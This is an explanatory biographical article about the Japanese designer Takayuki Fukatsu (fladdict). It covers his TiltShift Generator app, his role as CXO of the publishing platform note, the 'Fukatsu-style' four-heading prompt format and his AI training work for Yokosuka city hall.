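# Takayuki Fukatsu (fladdict): from interface designer to chief experience officer of note and commentator on generative AI

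## Who is Takayuki Fukatsu, and how did he go from Flash websites to iPhone apps and THE GUILD?

Takayuki Fukatsu (深津貴之) is a Japanese interface designer who blogs and posts as fladdict. He worked in web design, then made camera apps for the iPhone, and in 2013 founded the design collective THE GUILD. He is now chief experience officer (CXO) of note, a Japanese platform for publishing and selling writing and other work. A CXO is the executive responsible for how a company's product works for its users. According to his profile in *Launch of AI Dialogue & Relations Team* (2025), in which the public relations company Sunny Side Up announced his appointment as an adviser, he is also CXO of the legal-services company Bengo4.com and advises the city of Yokosuka on AI strategy. Many people in Japan know him better for his writing on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or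 other material on request.

### Flash, and three years at tha

Fukatsu spent three years at tha ltd., the studio of the web and interface designer Yugo Nakamura, and then went independent. This comes from a speaker biography by FITC, a Canadian organiser of design and technology conferences, which gives no dates. Nakamura set up the studio in 2004, according to Japan Design Committee's *Yugo Nakamura*, so Fukatsu can hardly have left before 2007.

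Nakamura had trained as an engineer, and he combined art direction, design and programming in his websites and videos. His credits include web direction for the clothing chain Uniqlo and the user interface of KDDI's INFOBAR smartphone. (A user interface, or UI, consists of the screens, buttons and gestures a person uses to operate software.) FITC's biography names no project that Fukatsu worked on there, so none of these should be credited to him. But someone working there could reasonably expect to do both design and programming.

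Flash made this practical on the web. It was a browser plug-in and authoring tool for animated, interactive web pages, made by Macromedia and later by Adobe, which discontinued it at the end of 2020. A designer drew shapes, animated them on a timeline, and attached code in Flash's own language, ActionScript, to control what happened when someone clicked or dragged. Because the drawing and the code were in one project, a designer who could code a little could build an idea and try it the same day, without writing a specification and waiting for an engineer.

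Code also let designers go beyond Flash's standard features. In *E in 3D*, a small experiment on the tutorial site kirupa.com, Yucel rendered a rotating solid letter even though Flash had no built-in support for 3D objects. He worked out the geometry in ActionScript, which took about a hundred calculations per frame, and warned that even simple 3D animation needed a lot of computing power. A designer who could program could make nearly anything in Flash as long as it didn't have to run fast, and speed would turn out to be Fukatsu's hardest problem too.

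### Art & Mobile

After that, Fukatsu made his own software full time and released it under the brand Art & Mobile. He wrote for the iPhone and for Adobe AIR, which let Flash applications run on the desktop outside the browser. His first iPhone apps included ToyCamera and QuadCamera, both released before September 2009, when the design site CreativeApplications.Net compared them with his upcoming app in its *TiltShift Generator iPhone Preview*. He was early to the App Store, which Apple had opened only in July 2008.

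The new app, TiltShift Generator, has the best documented history, because Fukatsu explained how he made it in *Exclusive Interview With TiltShift Generator*, published in June 2011 by the mobile photography site TheAppWhisperer. He was a fan of "fake miniature" pictures, photographs of real streets and buildings that look like shots of a model. Photographers get the effect with a tilt-shift lens, which tilts relative to the image plane so that only a narrow part of the scene stays sharp. Viewers take the thin zone of focus as a sign that the camera was very close to something very small. Fukatsu said such a lens cost $2,500 to $3,000, and he wanted to make the pictures without one.

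So he wrote a Flash web application for his own use and put it on his website, and visitors asked for an iPhone version. The first working prototype took him a week, and he then spent three months improving the interface and running beta tests. The iPhone's browser did not run Flash, so he spent another six weeks turning the Flash version into an iPhone app with a friend's help. The app was on sale by 2 September 2009, so he started around April if there were no breaks between these stages.

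He didn't know whether anyone would pay for it, but he was encouraged when another app, called TiltShift, had a brief success in Japan just as his own came out. He kept the original web and AIR versions available, and Cult of Mac's *Create Fake Miniature Pix With New Tilt-Shift App For iPhone* told readers they could try those free before spending 99 cents on the app. The price was supposed to rise to $2.99 after a week or two, but in January 2011 it was still, or again, 99 cents.

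An iPad version followed in April 2010, within a month of the first iPad going on sale in the United States. The launch text, reproduced in iClarified's *TiltShift Generator for Apple iPad* (2010), reported more than 170,000 downloads of the iPhone app. TheAppWhisperer printed the same number fourteen months later as though it were current, but it is better read as a count of the app's first eight months. The number very likely came from Art & Mobile itself.

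### What the interface did

A user first took a photograph or picked one from the phone's album. The controls then came in groups, one to a tab.

The blur tab kept either a circle or a straight strip of the picture sharp and put everything outside it out of focus. The user moved and resized the sharp area with their fingers and used a slider to set how gradually the focus fell away. The reviewer in TNW's *App Store Classics* (2011) preferred the strip for landscapes and city scenes and the circle for close-ups and portraits. In a view over a city, points along a horizontal band of the picture tend to lie at roughly the same distance from the camera, so a sharp strip is close to what a real lens would produce.

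The colour tab had sliders for saturation, brightness and contrast, each with a number that changed as the slider moved. The next step was vignetting, which darkened the edges of the picture. In the last step, the user could save the photograph, mail it or post it to Twitter without leaving the app. The app kept its settings for the next photograph, so users could reuse a look they liked.

Fukatsu told TheAppWhisperer that users only had to move through the tabs from left to right, so the row of tabs also served as the instructions. He arrived at this design mostly by taking things out. He reasoned that nobody wants to spend long editing a picture on a small screen, and that anyone willing to will use Photoshop instead. On this view, an extra function on a phone does harm even when it works well, because it makes the app compete with Photoshop, where it is bound to lose.

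Users didn't have to follow the tabs in order, though. TNW's reviewer often skipped the blur and opened the app just to raise the saturation and contrast of an ordinary photograph. Fukatsu may not have had this use in mind when he aimed the app at people who wanted a tilt-shift lens, but the tabs worked fine for it.

The same reviewer attributed much of the app's appeal to seeing each change almost instantly. To blur a picture, software replaces each point with a mixture of the points around it, and a heavier blur uses more of them. Doing this while the user's finger was still moving was difficult on a 2009 phone. Fukatsu said fast, high-quality blur processing was the hardest part of the project, harder than moving from a web interface to a phone one.

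He also thought the layout had caught on. He said many photo apps had since adopted tabs with controls that pop up at the bottom of the screen, and he called this "a kind of standard interface", though he hoped it hadn't already been popular before his app. His doubt is reasonable, because Apple's toolkit included tab bars and he praised Apple's interface guidelines in the same interview. Other developers could have used these to arrive at the same design without seeing TiltShift Generator.

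### Designer or developer?

Descriptions of Fukatsu in these years differ on how much of the programming he did himself. Cult of Mac called him a developer, while FITC called him a designer and developer. In December 2012, the Japanese technology site TechWave reprinted the announcement of a Tokyo design event where he was the first speaker. In it, the organisers credited him with planning, developing and designing his apps entirely alone.

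Fukatsu described his role more modestly. "I don't do coding so much but designs user interface", he told TheAppWhisperer when asked whether he would build apps for other companies (he answered "sometimes yes"). A friend helped with the iPhone version of TiltShift Generator, and the Twitter feature relied on Takuma Mori and his open-source program NatsuLion. Fukatsu may have been doing more of the work himself by 2012, but the interview is better evidence because the organisers' main example of his work was TiltShift Generator, which he did not make alone. He could program well enough to build a convincing prototype in a week, and he brought in other people when a project needed more than that.

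In 2011 he said that developers have to make what they like and need themselves, or they lose the passion to keep updating it. He seems to have followed his own advice. TheAppWhisperer reviewed a July 2011 version of TiltShift Generator, released almost two years after the app's launch, and he wanted to make a photo album app next because he needed one. He admired Instagram's approach but hoped to find a different one.

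By the end of 2012 he was teaching as well as making apps. At an event that December, with about a hundred places, he gave a half-hour talk titled "fladdict-style UI design" to executives, planners, designers and developers. The organisers listed a newer app, SuperPopCam, and his translation of a book on iPhone app design, and supposed that any iPhone developer would have come across his blog at least once. Although this was promotional copy, it suggests that the fladdict name was by then a selling point.

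The evening's theme was UI and user experience (UX), which covers everything a person goes through in using a product, including what it leads them to do. The advertised questions included how to evaluate UX and whether design or function matters more. Fukatsu's job description later shifted toward UX too. FITC had introduced him as an interactive designer, while Sunny Side Up described him in a 2025 profile as a service designer who concentrates on user behaviour and experience and helps companies plan new businesses and adopt new technology.

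### THE GUILD

Fukatsu founded THE GUILD in 2013. That December, it exhibited a paper pad for sketching smartphone apps at an app developers' event in Shibuya. According to the exhibitor's description, published by TechWave, the pad was printed with a grid at the actual size of an iPhone screen. Guide lines marked the positions of standard parts, such as the navigation bar at the top and the tab bar at the bottom. THE GUILD recommended using the pad with POP, an app that turned photographs of paper sketches into a mock-up that people could tap through.

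A button that looks big enough on a large sheet of paper may be too small for a thumb. A designer who draws at the phone's actual size notices this before anyone writes code.

THE GUILD's slogan was that an app is 90 per cent prototyping. By Fukatsu's own figures, the share for TiltShift Generator was about 70 per cent: he spent about fourteen of its twenty weeks on the prototype, the interface and the testing, and the last six on the iPhone version. The pad added an earlier step, so the process began with pencil instead of Flash.

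Beyond selling stationery, THE GUILD wanted to standardise tools and methods within its own team and with its clients and partners. It argued that if the whole industry used the same tools, everyone could reuse each other's know-how, and productivity and quality would rise sharply. It sold the stationery in an online shop rather than keeping the method private as a competitive advantage. Its exhibitor listing gave the address of Fukatsu's blog beside that of the shop.

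## What has he done as chief experience officer of note?

Anyone can post text, pictures, audio or video on note. Its operator, note inc., explains most of the site's design as company policy, so it is hard to tell which decisions were Fukatsu's.

### The company and how it earns money

Sadaaki Kato, a former editor who had produced several bestsellers, founded the company as Piece of Cake in December 2011. It opened its first publishing site, cakes, in 2012 and launched note in April 2014. It renamed itself note inc. in April 2020, closed cakes in August 2022 and listed its shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Growth Market on 21 December 2022. Unless another source is named, these dates and the figures below come from the company's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report for the year to November 2025.

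Writers set their own prices, from ¥100 up to ¥50,000, or ¥100,000 for those who pay ¥500 a month for a premium account. When a reader buys something, the company deducts a handling fee that ranges from 5 per cent for a credit card to 15 per cent for a charge to a phone bill. It then takes a platform fee of 10 per cent of what remains, or 20 per cent for subscription magazines. A writer who sells a ¥1,000 article to someone with a credit card therefore keeps ¥855. Most posts earn nothing, since only 24.3 per cent of what is on the site has a price.

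Businesses can also pay ¥80,000 a month for note pro, which gives them their own site on the same system. Note pro had 991 paying contracts in November 2025. Companies sponsor writing contests too, but that is a much smaller business.

Readers spent ¥21.3 billion on note in the year to November 2025, about 25 per cent more than the year before. The company's revenue was ¥4.14 billion, of which ¥3.3 billion came from note itself and ¥660 million from note pro. The company made a loss in each of the three years to November 2023, which it attributed to hiring and product development, and has been profitable since.

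By the end of that November, note had 11.1 million registered accounts, and about two million users had posted at least once. It held 69.6 million published items. Three years earlier it had just over 30 million, according to the chief financial officer, Yukihiro Kashima, in JAFCO's *Investee dialogue* (2023), an interview published by one of note's early investors. The company also reports 86.6 million monthly active users, but this figure counts browsers, so someone who reads on a phone and a laptop is counted twice.

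### Why a designer is among the executives

Posting on note is free, so the company mostly earns money when people keep publishing and others keep buying. It describes its business model as spending on the user interface and user experience, then recovering the money as sales on the site grow. More writers bring more posts, which bring more readers, who attract more writers. An awkward editing screen or an unpleasant comment section therefore costs the company money fairly directly, so it makes sense to have an executive responsible for the user experience.

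note inc.'s *About us*, a page for investors, goes further and presents design as one of three core strengths, alongside creative work and technology. It claims that the company's "superior UI/UX" is hard to imitate. That is doubtful for individual features, because a competitor could leave out rankings or adverts tomorrow. The writers and readers already on note would be much harder to copy.

Fukatsu was probably CXO by September 2018, when Kashima joined the company, which had about thirty people. Describing how he and Kato divided the work at that time, Kashima told JAFCO that he trusted Kato's judgement on products and that, with Fukatsu as CXO, note had "a powerful team for product development and UI/UX".

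He was still CXO after 1 December 2025. The note inc. page lists him in that role alongside two executive officers, Yuki Hirayama and Akira Yoneoka, who started that day. It doesn't list him as a director or an executive officer, and it names a separate CDO, Yu Uno, as the other head of design. He also has a post at Bengo4.com, so he probably doesn't spend all of his working time on note.

Someone other than Fukatsu now seems to have day-to-day responsibility for the product. In its notice of those two appointments, *note株式会社、新執行役員就任のお知らせ* (2025), note inc. described Yoneoka as head of the note business, working on both its commercial and product sides. The company also credited him, a former Amazon Japan employee, with contributing to the growth in sales.

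It is unclear how much of note's success to attribute to Fukatsu. After Kashima praised the product team in the JAFCO interview, the interviewer remarked that the service had begun to grow steadily around 2018. Neither man came closer than that to crediting Fukatsu with the growth. Kashima explained that early adopters came first, then the general public and companies, until there was enough content for growth to sustain itself. More recently, note inc. has pointed to steady improvements in the site's functions and a general rise in spending on online content. Fukatsu may well have contributed to the improvements, but nobody has measured how much.

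### Fewer fights

Scrapbox's *fladdict*, a short wiki entry about him, gives his goal at note as reducing unnecessary fights and aggression on the internet and reviving "a diverse highway of knowledge". The entry is weak evidence for his own words, because it is secondhand and wrongly lists him as CXO of THE GUILD instead of note. But the goal fits the reasons that note inc. gives for two of its best-known decisions.

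The first was to have no rankings. The company argues that a public list of the most-read posts fills up with those that have the most provocative headlines, and that writers see what reaches the top and over time produce more of it. Note inc. expects that without the list, people will write what they want and the range of posts will stay wide. Kashima told JAFCO that he applied the same idea to hiring, looking for recruits who would fit a company that valued the site's atmosphere and wanted it to develop "without competing with others".

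On note, readers and company staff pick out posts, and machine-learning software recommends others to the people it predicts will like them. This removes the public ranking and the incentive to write for it, but some posts will still get far more attention than others. Writers can also study what the software tends to recommend, although that is harder than reading a top-ten list.

Sales on note are unevenly spread. The company reports that its 1,000 best-selling creators sold an average of ¥15.15 million each in the year to November 2025. Their combined sales of ¥15.15 billion were about 71 per cent of all reader spending, assuming the company counted sales and spending in the same way. This doesn't refute the argument about rankings, which concerns what people write rather than what they earn. But it does mean that "diversity" on note describes the site's content and is a poor guide to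 how sales are distributed.

The second decision was to show no adverts on posts. A site funded by advertising earns more with every page view, and angry arguments attract many of them. The company blames this arrangement for much of the fake news and extreme language online, and for how little most writers earn. Writers who earn their income from sales gain nothing from angry readers who don't buy. note inc. says that people are therefore less likely to provoke others for page views on note, and that readers can concentrate on the work. It gives no figures for disputes or abusive comments before or after the decision, so its argument is plausible but unproven.

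This approach also has limits. A writer can still start a fight in a free post to attract buyers for a paid one. Charging readers also rewards certain kinds of content. The company acknowledges that a relatively large share of sales comes from subjects where readers hope for financial gain, such as horse-racing and other legal betting, business, investment and IT. It treats this as a business risk because a fall in those categories would hurt its results. It has responded by featuring a wider range of subjects on the front page and building up its income from business customers. The dependence is awkward for a platform that set out to be a home for all kinds of creative work, and dropping adverts did not prevent it.

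### Keeping people writing, and keeping them civil

The company's mission is to enable anyone to start creating and to continue, and continuing is usually harder. Someone who publishes three essays and gets no response will probably not write a fourth. Readers on note can respond easily by pressing a button called *suki* ("I like it"), and they can also comment or follow a writer.

Regular income gives writers another reason to keep writing. In July 2022 the company replaced Circles, a feature for running a community with a monthly fee, with Memberships, intended for every kind of creative work. Members can receive exclusive posts, discounts or invitations to events, and the writer gets income that doesn't depend on each new article selling. The company expected Memberships to lead to longer relationships between writers and readers. Total sales have grown since then, but the company does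 not attribute any particular part of the growth to this change.

Since April 2018, the company has run a programme that introduces promising writers to publishers, broadcasters and other media partners, including the newspaper group Nikkei and TV Tokyo. By the 2026 report, more than 320 works from note had become books. This cumulative total includes works that the company brought out with its partners, so not all of them can be credited to the programme.

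Incentives do not stop all abuse, so note also uses conventional moderation. It publishes rules and community guidelines, and runs study sessions on copyright and other law for people who post. Software scans for unsuitable material, and a dedicated team patrols the site. When a post or comment breaks the rules, the company can delete it or suspend the account. The company also heads the Creator Economy Association, an industry body that has set up a study group on countering online abuse.

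note inc. acknowledges that this does not always work. It warns investors that abusive or misleading posts could drive users away and set off a public backlash if it handles them badly. It rates the likelihood as medium and the potential damage as large. Its stated remedies are better detection and regular revision of its internal standards. It does not disclose how many posts it removes or how quickly, so outsiders cannot judge its moderation.

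### AI on note

Generative AI makes several of these problems harder. The company welcomes it as a way for more people to create, and its AI Assistant, which uses Google's Gemini model, helps people write articles. But it also acknowledges concerns about mass-produced, uniform content, which is similar to what it feared rankings would produce. It also expects automatic generation to lead to more malicious posts and misinformation.

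It has kept investing all the same. In December 2023 it set up a subsidiary, note AI creative, to develop AI tools. Google bought new shares for about ¥500 million in January 2025, roughly 6 per cent of the company, under an agreement to collaborate on AI features for the platform. The South Korean internet company NAVER invested about ¥2 billion that December, paying nearly three times as much per share. That deal covers AI and the joint development of comics, animation and drama for international audiences.

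In July 2025 note inc. made its first investment in a startup, an AI editing service called StoryHub. note inc.'s announcement, *note、オールインワンAI編集アシスタント開発のStoryHub株式会社に初のスタートアップ出資* (2025), describes AI as an assistant that should bring out a person's own sensibility and point of view. note inc. also sells an AI writing service, which more than 170 companies and local governments have adopted.

The company's policy on creators' work has two main parts. Writers can use a setting to signal that they don't want AI companies to collect their posts as training data. The setting doesn't block collection, so its value depends on whether those companies respect it. Separately, the company has begun supplying AI developers with posts from writers who don't object and passing payment on to those writers.

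It is also working on a database that would instead pay owners according to how much their articles are used, as part of GENIAC, a government-backed programme for generative AI. An AI system would look up articles when it answers a question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Each use could then be counted, which is very hard to do once a model has been trained on the text. The company wants publishers, news organisations and academic institutions to contribute as well.

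Fukatsu's part in this work is poorly documented. When note inc. gave every employee the AI code editor Cursor, its announcement quoted the chief technology officer, Yuichi Kon, who called AI agents partners that extend people's creativity. Fukatsu does appear in the announcement of an automatic translation trial, which uses Google's AI to translate Japanese posts into English and lets writers choose whether to take part. The announcement, *note、コンテンツのグローバル展開を開始*, links to a post from his fladdict account as its example of a translated article. His title alone is not enough to credit him with the AI Assistant or the training-data policy.

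## How did a designer become a well-known voice on generative AI?

Fukatsu is known in AI more for what he published under his own name than for his work at note, especially an essay about image generators and a prompt format that people in Japan now call by his surname.

### The image generators of 2022

Three systems that generate pictures from written descriptions appeared in 2022. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 came in April, Google's Imagen in May and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in August. Kiyoharu Aizawa, a professor at the University of Tokyo, listed these dates in lecture slides in June 2023 and compared the run of new models to the Cambrian explosion.

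All three are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Early diffusion models took no instructions, or only a category from a fixed list, according to Scrapbox's *Stable Diffusion*, a page of personal notes. A 2021 model, GLIDE, accepted free text, and later systems did the same. Anyone who could describe a picture could now ask for one, so the wording of the request began to matter a great deal.

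Stable Diffusion got particular attention because Stability AI gave away the whole model on 22 August. A week later, Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that people could try it free on a website or, with a powerful enough graphics card, download it and run it on their own computer. They could also use it commercially. Programmers could therefore build on the model itself, and Aizawa noted that new variants kept appearing.

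Fukatsu wrote about all this on note, in an essay titled 世界変革の前夜は思ったより静か (roughly, "The eve of a world transformation is quieter than I expected"). The Scrapbox user called it the article they had seen go viral in Japan, though this is one person's impression, without reader numbers. The notes list the essay beside an invitation to Stable Diffusion's beta test, so he probably wrote it around the time of the August release.

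In the title, he makes the large claim that a transformation was close and few people had noticed. "World transformation" is too vague to judge right or wrong, but generative AI did spread quickly, and fairly quietly, into some routine work. Seventeen months after Stable Diffusion's release, Kobe's city government published sample prompts for 35 kinds of office work, including surveys, complaint replies and meeting minutes.

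He also interviewed the chief executive of Stable Diffusion's developer about a "new era" for AI business, in a piece published by the business news site DIAMOND SIGNAL. The headline introduced him as Fukatsu of THE GUILD, so his qualification for the interview was still his standing as a designer. Image generation was a natural subject for him, because he had struggled in 2009 to make a phone blur photographs fast enough, and Stable Diffusion was a free program that could generate whole photographs.

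### A prompt with headings

A prompt is the instruction a person gives to a generative AI system. It is usually text, though OpenAI's *Prompting* (2025) also counts images, audio and shared files. Most people probably write their prompts as single casual sentences.

The Fukatsu-style prompt (深津式プロンプト) divides a request into four labelled parts. The instruction describes the task and often gives the model a role, such as a city press officer. The constraints cover things like length, audience and language. The input is the material to work on, such as a letter or meeting minutes. The output comes last, either as an empty heading for the model to write under or as a description of the answer's form.

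WEEL, a Japanese AI company, gives a short example prompt under the name 深津式 ("Fukatsu-style") for a Japanese article of about 2,000 characters on whether the law should regulate AI. Its headings are Instruction, Constraint and Output, the last of which is left blank. There is no input because the model has no existing text to rewrite. The article's subject appears among the constraints, so the categories are evidently loose.

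WEEL doesn't date the layout or trace it to a particular talk or post. The name is some evidence of his reach, since people rarely attach a surname to a technique unless they expect others to recognise it. He had encouraged the habit of naming methods after him with his 2012 talk on "fladdict-style UI design".

### Why the layout should help

A language model learns from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to predict what comes after a prompt. Google Cloud compares it to a sophisticated autocomplete tool. A prompt that stops just after the heading "Output" looks like a form with one box left to fill in, so the most likely continuation is the article itself rather than a comment about it or another constraint. Google's guide to prompting Gemini lists unfinished text for the model to continue as one of four kinds of input, along with questions, tasks and things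 to operate on.

The headings also separate the request from the material. Official letters often contain instructions to the reader, such as "return the enclosed form by the 31st". If someone pastes a letter directly below a request, the model has to distinguish the letter's instructions from the user's. A label makes that easier, although it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction in the pasted text. Google Cloud says that order, labels and dividing marks can all affect the quality of a response, and advises people to test their prompts rigorously because there is no right or wrong way to design one.

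An empty "Constraints" heading also guides the person typing, by reminding them to think about who will read the result and how long it should be. The row of tabs in TiltShift Generator guided users in much the same way, and Fukatsu's training as an interface designer may have influenced this part of the prompt layout most.

### A notice rewritten for residents

Suppose a ward office has to send a resident this notice:

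> For your application of 1 June, the ward office will pay ¥300,000 directly to the medical institution and ¥200,000 to your designated account, for a total of ¥500,000.

An employee in a hurry might paste it into a chatbot and add, "Please make this easier to understand." That prompt doesn't specify how much the reader knows or which details matter, so the model could reasonably answer that the resident will receive ¥500,000. That answer is easy to understand, but the resident would be left waiting for ¥300,000 that was always going to the hospital.

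In the four-part layout, the request might look like this:

> Instruction: You write letters to residents for a ward office. Rewrite the input text, following the constraints.
>
> Constraints: Write for someone who has never heard of this payment. Keep every date and amount. Make clear how much will reach the resident's own bank account. Add no new facts. Use at most four short sentences.
>
> Input: (the notice above)
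>
> Output: A letter that begins with the amount going into the resident's account.

A good answer would open with "We will pay ¥200,000 into your bank account" and then explain that the hospital is getting the other ¥300,000 directly. Most of the improvement comes from the third constraint, which the employee could write only after noticing that a resident might misread the total. The same sentences would probably work nearly as well in an ordinary paragraph, and the headings help mainly by making the employee think of what to include.

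The amounts come from a sample letter in Kobe City's *生成AIによる市役所の業務効率化* (2024), a collection of prompts for staff. In Kobe's version, the task was to translate the letter for a foreign resident. The result had to be clear to someone unfamiliar with the scheme, use fixed translations for the names of the scheme and the department, and include every number. Kobe told staff to check it, for example by translating it back into Japanese, and to keep names and other personal details out of the prompt.

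### How far the layout spread

Kobe's collection is the closest match to the layout among public documents of the period. At least 18 of its 35 prompts use the heading 命令書 ("instruction sheet"), and several add 制約条件 ("constraints"), 入力文 ("input text") or 出力文の形式 ("output format"). The prompts carry no credit to Fukatsu, who became an AI adviser to Yokosuka, not Kobe.

Others divided prompts in similar ways. Aichi Prefecture's *有効なプロンプト（AIに対する指示）の例*, a sheet of sample prompts, first gives the model a role (prefectural employee) and a purpose (planning a new online service), then the constraints, and finally the instruction. The user asks for three ideas for a service for people aged 50 to 70, then picks one and asks for details in an ordinary sentence. In the medical journal article *AIを用いた研究支援と論文執筆*, Naoya Yanagi (2025) split prompts for clinical researchers into instructions, conditions and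 information, separated by rows of hash marks. He also advised putting the request first and having the model ask about anything unclear.

Not all of these can be traced to Fukatsu. At a 2024 event, the accounting software company Yayoi taught a division into instruction, context, input data and output format, using a recipe for one portion of meat and potatoes as its example. It credited the Prompt Engineering Guide, an online reference. Learn Prompting, an online course, lists role, instruction, examples and context as common parts of a prompt, but says that their order isn't fixed and that not all are required. Anyone who separates a request into its parts will end up with something similar. Kobe's wording and order are close enough to Fukatsu's that its staff may well have seen his version, but the general idea had several sources.

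Kobe's collection is also useful because its staff recorded what went wrong. They found that models often ignored constraints involving dates and numbers. This is a problem for WEEL's 2,000-character article, and a bigger one for another prompt on the same page, which requires kanji, hiragana and katakana in a ratio of 2:7:1. Staff also warned that the same prompt doesn't always give the same result. They got better answers by discussing a reply with the model than by trying to write a perfect prompt the first time.

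One of their examples is a prompt for drafting a reply to a resident who has complained about noise from waterworks. Kobe says the prompt tells the model to apologise but not to offer compensation, yet the printed constraints mention neither. They only tell the model to follow the city's staff code and explain why water mains need protection against earthquakes. A hurried reader would assume that the prompt was complete because all four headings are there.

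### What current guidance keeps

These prompts date from a time when length limits were fairly short. Kobe's staff couldn't fit a whole city policy into a prompt, so they chose which passages to include. For one routine email they used two messages, first asking ChatGPT to memorise a standard form and then asking it to write the email. Both habits now look dated. OpenAI's guidance, last updated in May 2026, tells users to put the background and related instructions into one request, because GPT-5 handles long prompts and multiple steps better. If the answer isn't right, users can correct it in the same conversation.

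The content of the four parts has lasted much better than the headings. OpenAI still recommends stating the task, giving relevant background and describing the answer you want. It says that naming a role, an audience or a format gives the most accurate and relevant results, even though GPT-5 is better at inferring what users leave unsaid. But it also says there is no single perfect prompt, and suggests treating the exchange as a simple conversation with a colleague, which people would rarely organize under headings.

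People still use the headings for longer or repeated tasks. A Google Cloud template has labelled blocks for the model's role and objective, the instructions, the constraints, the context and the output format. Everything after the instructions is optional. The template also has space for worked examples and a final block that repeats the most important constraints, which Fukatsu's four parts do not include.

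Advice about roles has become less uniform. Kobe's staff cast the model as a clerk with 30 years' experience in general affairs, based on several real colleagues, and thought the answers improved. Another of their prompts told the model it was a god of setting exam questions. Google's prompt-writing guide, *プロンプトの書き方* (2024), instead has users describe themselves, for instance as a Spanish teacher planning a cultural activity, and then specify who will read the result. A teacher can supply those facts without inventing a character, and they give the model more information about what she needs.

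## What has he advised public bodies to do with AI, and what does he say about its risks?

By January 2024, when Kobe published its prompts, Yokosuka had been using ChatGPT across its city offices for nine months, and Fukatsu had been advising the city on AI strategy for seven. Yokosuka is a port south of Tokyo with a large US naval base. It has about 364,000 residents, roughly a tenth fewer than in 2015, and about a third of them are elderly. The city expects to have fewer staff for more complicated work. Its offices produce a lot of text, so using AI for drafting seemed an easy way to save time.

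### ChatGPT at Yokosuka's city hall

On 29 March 2023 Yokosuka's mayor asked officials to look into uses for ChatGPT. The city's digital government office was already following the technology, and a trial across the whole city hall began on 20 April. The Japan Times (2023) reported that roughly 4,000 employees took part and that no other Japanese municipality had used ChatGPT in its offices before. Fukatsu became adviser on 1 June, and full use began on 5 June. Most of these dates come from *横須賀市における生成ＡＩの活用について*, a set of slides by Kohei Ota (2024), the head of the digital government office.

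The trial was six weeks old when Fukatsu took the post, so he probably did not make the decision to start it. He later told staff in Tokyo that he had heard the decision came from the mayor.

The city put ChatGPT inside LoGo Chat, a messaging tool that its staff had used since the 2020 financial year, so nobody had to learn a new program. This was also cheap, because the city paid only for the text that passed through OpenAI's system, which came to ¥551,539 for the year to March 2024.

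Fukatsu's best-documented work there is the staff training. He designed a hands-on workshop and ran it in two parts, in July and August 2023. About 400 people took each part, including those who watched a recording, according to *生成AIを使った行政のアップデートへの挑戦*, a case sheet that Yokosuka wrote for other municipalities.

At first, many staff used ChatGPT as a search engine, asked it for specific facts and complained that the answers were wrong. The city credits its staff newsletter, among other measures, with correcting this habit. Asaba, an employee who took the training and entered the city's ChatGPT contest, had a more ambitious use for it. In *ChatGPT×Garoon連携でスケジュール管理*, she presented a way to connect ChatGPT to the office calendar and use it as a personal secretary. But she works in the digital government office, so she is not a typical trainee.

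The city also has an agreement with note inc., where Fukatsu is an executive. In August 2023 the city opened a magazine on note in which municipalities share their experience with AI, and 22 of them had joined by the time the Internal Affairs Ministry wrote up the project. Yokosuka lists the agreement and Fukatsu's appointment among the benefits of the publicity it received. It doesn't say whether he had a part in the agreement.

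### What the city's numbers measure

In 2024 Yokosuka reported that about 2,300 of its 3,800 staff used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT was saving at least 22,700 hours a year. Ota said the methods were surveys, interviews and analysis of the usage logs. The city calculated the hours by multiplying the number of users by an estimated saving per task, so the figure is a projection rather than a measurement of time saved.

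The projection is fairly modest, at just under ten hours a year for each of the 2,300 users, or two to three minutes per working day. Even if the true saving were a tenth of the estimate, the city would have paid only about ¥240 in fees for each hour saved, excluding the cost of training and project staff.

But the estimate is weak evidence of Fukatsu's influence, because the city calculated it from conditions on 5 June 2023, four days after he became adviser and a month before his first workshop.

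The number of users is more recent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of his work either. The training reached at most about 800 people, assuming nobody attended both parts, so at least 1,500 of the 2,300 users had not taken it. Some may have picked up his methods from colleagues. Others may have started because of the newsletter, the contest or the heavy press coverage, or because ChatGPT had appeared in a tool they opened every day. To separate these effects, the city would have needed to train some departments before others and compare their logs.

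In a staff survey in September 2023, 85.6 per cent said that using ChatGPT would raise their efficiency slightly or greatly. The survey came just after the second workshop, but it was about ChatGPT, not the training. In an interview with Recruit Shingaku Soken (2024), an education research institute, Ota said that planning staff used it heavily, as he had expected, and so did firefighters. When firefighters move to a desk job, they suddenly have to write documents and study law. He suspected that AI helps people least comfortable with computers the most.

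By July 2026, use had risen to about 2,900 of 4,200 staff, or roughly 70 per cent, according to *生成ＡＩ開国の地 横須賀から描くＡＩの未来*, a lecture by the current head of the digital government office (Oshima, 2026). The lecture gives no new estimate of hours saved. The city had also moved on to services for residents, including an AI that people can talk to about their worries at any hour, in Japanese or English, and that leaves serious cases to human counsellors. Oshima mentions Fukatsu only in connection with the staff training.

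It is unclear whether he was still adviser at that point. Oshima gives him the title when describing how the city had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT since 2023, so it may refer to an earlier period. The latest clear evidence is a 2025 company profile that lists the role as current.

Yokosuka was early in using generative AI. In *自治体におけるAIの利活用促進に向けて* (2025), Matsuba, an Internal Affairs Ministry official, reported that 87.2 per cent of prefectures had adopted it, but only 29.9 per cent of municipalities outside the largest cities. In a separate survey reported by DX Magazine (2026), 78.2 per cent of responding municipalities had made a start, but that is less than adoption, and keen municipalities may have been more likely to respond. In the same survey, 82.7 per cent named staff skills as a problem, so training like Fukatsu's is still in demand.

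### How to get staff to use AI

In September 2024 Fukatsu answered 14 written questions from Tokyo government staff after a seminar. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government published the answers, most of which are a sentence or two long. One employee said that all staff had Microsoft Copilot but few used it, and asked what Tokyo could learn from Yokosuka.

Fukatsu thought the best method was to tie AI use closely to appraisal and pay. The second best was to make it run automatically, so that it takes no will or effort, and the third was to make it entertaining.

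He gave no reasons for this order, and it's an odd lesson to draw from Yokosuka. The city's accounts describe no link between ChatGPT and anyone's pay. Ota even argues in the slides that money can buy systems and security but "not the motivation of staff". Yokosuka relied much more on the method Fukatsu put last. It published a deliberately easy-to-read newsletter for people in their forties and fifties, and its contest drew 52 entries from across city hall, including a fire station.

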